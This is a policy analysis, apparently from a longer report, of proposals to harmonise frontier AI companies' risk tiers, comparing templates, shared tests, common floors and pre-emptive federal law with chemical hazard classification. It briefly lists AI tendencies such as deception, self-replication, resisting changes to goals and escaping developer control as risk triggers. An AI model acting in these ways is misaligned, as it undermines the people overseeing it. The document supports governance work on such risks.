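Outsiders can't easily tell which company is stricter. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private tests, so a company can claim commitments similar to a competitor's while using a weaker trigger. Caputo and colleagues want regulators to see how much each developer adds to the total risk. Shared criteria would help outsiders compare companies and help regulators see each developer's contribution, but only partly. Companies in the EU classify chemicals under shared criteria and still report conflicting classifications for about a fifth of substances.

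A shared trigger would also help auditors, who could hold two companies to the same test. California's attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no standard for how strict the framework must be. European inspectors could check hazardous mixtures against one standard because every supplier had to follow the same regulation, and they found faults in 44% of the mixtures they checked.

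Reducing duplicated paperwork is a weaker reason to align AI risk tiers than it was to align chemical hazard classifications, because so few companies build frontier models. Even for chemicals, 61% of respondents in the EU's 2017 study had seen no savings from wider adoption of the Globally Harmonized System (GHS).

The companies themselves stress competition. If two companies have equally dangerous models, and one spends a month adding safeguards while the other releases at once, the careful company loses customers and the danger reaches the public anyway. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's expectation that its framework will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". A minimum that applied to everyone would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. The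 GHS offers little evidence on this because it leaves safeguards to each country. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme did cover companies' conduct, but one study found that its members' plants did worse on pollution than similar plants outside it.

### Templates, crosswalks and lists

Under the loosest option, companies keep their own scales but describe them in the same order. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template of this kind. METR wrote it as the policy of an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain, so any company can copy the text and fill in the gaps. The August 2025 version mainly followed the EU's Code of Practice. In November METR added the requirements of California's SB 53, along with a key showing which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. A company could use one document for both,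 although METR warns that the example may not fully comply with either.

The August version includes a sample tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer would need level 3 security on the RAND scale before building such a model, and would have to check users' identities before giving them access to its advanced hacking abilities. But METR tells developers to "feel free to adopt alternative commitments", so two companies could complete the template with very different thresholds, such as eight hours and eighty.

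The risk is that a neatly formatted document can make an unsafe policy look safe. METR tried to prevent this in November by adding that it did not believe the example was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Chemical data sheets have the same weakness. Reviewers judged 36% of nanomaterial suppliers' sheets unreliable, even though the suppliers used the standard format. But the template requires few resources, and a missing commitment is easier to spot when every company has a heading for it.

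A crosswalk requires more judgement because someone has to decide which levels match. Some cells would also be empty, since not every policy has the same provisions. Anterola and colleagues note that of the twelve policies in METR's survey, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Chemical exporters could check the LD50 when two grades didn't match, but an AI crosswalk has no agreed measurement to check against.

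A shared list of dangerous abilities would fill some of the gaps, because companies would all look for the same abilities even if each set its own thresholds. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's own scaling policy had no cyber threshold at the time, a gap that a shared list could catch.

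METR's more detailed template lists abilities that could be precursors to a disaster, including deception, self-replication, self-awareness and tool use. It also has developers consider a model's tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals, and the conditions of its use, such as weak oversight.

Companies given a list of risks may not look for others. The EU's Code guards against this by requiring signatories to search for systemic risks besides the four compulsory ones. The GHS had no such rule for governments, and twenty years after its adoption the EU had to add its own classes for chemicals that disrupt hormones.

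### Testing models in the same way

Companies could use the same test but set different thresholds. If one company required safeguards once a model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and another required them at six, outsiders could still compare their models.

Caputo and colleagues would also share some of the other inputs. They suggest that governments are better placed than AI companies to survey malicious groups and estimate what they can do. This would help with the conversion problem, because two companies that used the same official estimate of the number and skill of attackers would have one less reason to disagree about expected harm.

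One American proposal would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the centre could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute thinks the requirement would have real force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up. For example, if five laboratories submitted models on the same day, the centre had two teams, and each test took the full 30 days allowed, three of the models could be released without a completed test.

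The same proposal relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from scratch. With only about five frontier laboratories to assess, the institute thinks a government-run service could be faster. Private testing also creates bad incentives. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which Politico published in October, would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The undercutting on safety that the system is meant to prevent among AI companies would then happen among their auditors.

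Of these options, common measurements have the best precedent in chemical classification, where the GHS negotiators built on tests that everyone already trusted. But a standards body for AI would have to keep replacing its tests as models became too capable for them.

### A common floor

With a common floor, companies keep their own scales but accept the same minimum trigger for stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues argue that this would reduce the pressure to match a careless rival, because outsiders could see who had fallen below the minimum. Under their floor for cyber risk, a single completed attack on AISI's simulated company network would trigger the stronger safeguards.

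Anterola and colleagues expect the floor to make comparison and audits possible now, but enforcement possible only if some body gains the power to audit companies and impose consequences. Until then, a company could cross the floor, admit it and continue without penalty.

Amodei (2026) proposes putting the minimum into law. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, gives what he calls "an early outline" of federal legislation with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace of progress.

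The last principle comes closest to shared tiers. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, Parekh (2026) explains that Amodei had suggested two methods in September. A government could limit the computing power companies use for research on new capabilities, or block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei now prefers thresholds, run by a qualified agency, because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing only slows it down. The agency could stop a company from training or releasing a model.

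Most of the remaining measures are procedural. Companies would have to assess models they use only internally, and evaluators embedded in the companies would work much as bank examiners do. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day version.

OpenAI published a similar idea on the same day. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. These thresholds amount to risk tiers, though they are not called that. Parekh notes that OpenAI gives government no role and proposes no means of enforcement. Amodei, by contrast, thinks that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

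David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a lab with a single family of models, but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

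The chemical record supports Sacks's view of who pays, because small American companies still had to spend more per product than large exporters did. The cost was tiny compared with most firms' profits, but an AI audit with embedded evaluators would cost far more than a chemical label.

There are two ways to answer Sacks's objection, and they conflict. A law could exempt small companies, as California's does from its fullest duties. Or it could cover companies of every size but apply only to models with a dangerous capability, which would leave out a small firm's invoice-sorting model. The exemption protects startups better, but the capability trigger better addresses safety advocates' concern that small models can also be dangerous, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Sacks's objection is strongest against a law that requires expensive tests just to show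 that a harmless model is harmless. A cheap first filter, such as training compute, would spare most of these models the tests.

A common floor may also end up only as strict as the least cautious company will accept. Anterola and colleagues set the speed in their research floor in much this way. They would let companies be stricter, but companies may treat an officially approved minimum as sufficient. The GHS also lowered the grade of some chemicals in American workplaces from "toxic" to "harmful".

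### One set of tiers

Caputo and colleagues propose a "gold standard" for the whole scale, not only a floor. They would define tiers by the probability and severity of harm wherever possible. Where nobody can estimate these, risk managers would describe harmful scenarios and assign the highest tier to a scenario that could happen in full. They would define tiers by capabilities alone only if scenarios didn't work either.

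A model would receive a tier several times during its life. If a company's forecast, based on planned computing power and data, put a future model in the "dangerous" tier, the company would have to guard the model's files against theft from the start of training and prepare other safeguards for later. It would test the model during training, at the end of the main training run, and after adding refusals. If someone discovered a new way around those refusals a year after release, the model could move up a tier and need more protection, even though its abilities had not changed.

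The memo leaves open who would choose the safeguards. Under a risk budget, a company could use any mix of measures that lowers the risk enough. Caputo and colleagues imagine a measure that makes it 10% harder to get harmful help from a model and costs $500,000. If another measure achieved the same for $200,000, the company could use that one, and developers would have a reason to invent cheaper safeguards. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe safeguards for each tier regardless of cost. This makes more sense where the science is weak or the regulator doesn't trust the company's estimates, and the memo gives protection against the theft of model weights as a possible example.

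The obvious objection is that nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to set a standard, and Caputo and colleagues largely agree. They reply that attempting one would show where research is missing, and that even imperfect risk management could prevent serious harm. They would start with cybersecurity, because small incidents should come before large ones and companies already report many attacks. That is probably the right place to start, but even in this easier case, the estimate of worldwide cybercrime that Anterola and colleagues used has a tenfold range.

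Another difficulty is that tiers which can delay a release may also delay benefits, such as a medical discovery. The memo accepts that a complete system should count such losses but would leave them out for now, because nobody knows how to compare, for example, economic growth with the expected deaths from a terrorist attack. The GHS negotiators could avoid this question because a hazard label does not stop anyone from selling the chemical. Caputo and colleagues would attach safeguards to every tier, so their proposal requires more agreement than the GHS negotiators reached in thirteen years.

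### One law above the others

In the United States, the tightest form of alignment is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework must override state rules to be worthwhile, because a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

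A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A time limit lets states regulate again if the federal rules prove weak, but three years is a long time in this field.

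In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which became the main comparison for Anthropic's leaked bill. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. The California and New York laws center on disclosure and incident reporting, so the draft might have left little of either law in force.

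The draft would give the federal government a narrow power to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

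The draft uses California's figures for a different purpose, so the protection it gives can be very different. California uses them to define the risks that a company must address in its framework, while the draft uses them to limit when the government can intervene. A model that could make such an attack possible next year might pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition, but that risk might not be imminent enough for the government to block the model under the draft.

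Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. He also fears that passing a weak law would prevent a stronger one from passing. Anthropic admitted that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

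Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft more fully. He said it put ideas the company had published months earlier into legal language for a few congressional offices. He added that it did not include everything Anthropic would like, and that some newer ideas were still too undeveloped to write into a bill. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft from a leading company becomes a template or anchor for what follows. Both points can be true, in which case an industry's unfinished ideas could become rules for everyone.

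Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's position on state laws had changed. According to Parekh, he now wants any federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed in most areas. He also thinks that compliance should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. This is closer to a common floor than to a single law, although federal law could still override state laws in some areas. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing AI legislation, but President Trump would still have to sign it, and his administration has tried to curtail state AI laws.

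Chemical regulation offers evidence on both sides of this argument. The GHS spread to about 80 countries without any power to override their laws. The EU has a single binding regulation that made the criteria uniform, but companies still classified the same substance differently.

### Objections that apply to every option

A shared threshold may make a mistake harder to correct. If Congress had adopted Anthropic's April 2026 test for automated research, American law would have contained a definition that Anthropic itself replaced in July. Amodei's plan partly avoids this by leaving the thresholds to an agency, which can revise them faster than Congress can. Revisions could still be slow, however. Several large economies still apply the seventh edition of the GHS, four editions behind the latest.

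Alignment can also end useful experiments. OpenAI's "Critical" grade for cyberattacks had no equivalent at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so a scale limited to what the three companies had in common would have left it out. AISI later found a large gap in hacking ability at that boundary. Amodei believes good practices can spread without a rule, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in copying them. That may work for practices that attract staff, but a costly delay to a release is harder to justify to investors. The EU's extra hazard classes suggest that experiments can continue under a shared system if it sets only a minimum.

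When companies share a system for assessing risk, one error can affect all of them. Suppose three companies have similar dangerous models, and each company's test has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on the same test, and it fails for the same reason each time, the chance is 20%. The average number of missed models is the same in both cases, but separate tests make it far more likely that at least one company detects the danger. Companies can recover most of this benefit by running their own tests alongside the shared one. Malaysia's chemical list illustrates the risk of omitting that second check, because a country that copies another's classifications also copies its mistakes.

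Another concern is who writes the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to regulate. Caputo and colleagues warn that companies could also capture auditors and regulators. But much of the expertise is inside the companies. Industry took part in the GHS negotiations too, but so did workers and governments, and every major existing system had to change. An AI standard that required no change to the leading company's policy would deserve more suspicion.

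### Europe, Britain and the Manchester Compact

A formal European standard for general-purpose models, if the Commission requested one, could carry more legal weight than any voluntary agreement, but it might not align tiers. If standards bodies simply turned the Code of Practice into a standard, companies would have to define tiers by the same method but could still choose their own cut-off points.

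Britain is trying to reach an agreement among governments first. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The plan has four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
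- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these four is a tier or a threshold, so a country could accept them all and still let each company decide what counts as a dangerous model.

The technical work may be more relevant to tiers. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. If the standards specified tests, they could bring governments closer to common measurements. AISI has also offered its expertise to other countries, which would help because two governments are more likely to get the same result if the same people have trained their testers.

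Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Britain would then not have to rewrite its own scale to match an international one, as the founders of the GHS had to, but British law would have to wait for other countries. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, names American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles. Broad principles are the easiest for such a group of countries to sign. The governments at Rio in 1992 also began with a general goal, and their experts needed ten more years to agree on the categories.

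The table shows what each current effort would align if it succeeded.

| Effort | Position in early December 2026 | Tiers or procedures? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's template | Available for any company to use | Procedures; its sample tiers are optional |
| Floors proposed by Anterola and colleagues | Research proposal, with no usable floor for biology | One minimum tier in each area |
| European standard for general-purpose models | Not requested as of October | Procedures, unless it added cut-off points |
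| AISI's international standards | Due before the G20 meeting in Miami | Possibly measurements |
| Manchester Compact | A goal for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Procedures |
| Anthropic's leaked federal bill | Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it | Procedures, with one shared trigger for blocking a model |
| Amodei's November plan | Outline for legislation | Both, if an agency set the capability thresholds |
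| OpenAI's shared limits | Proposal with no enforcement | Tiers in principle |
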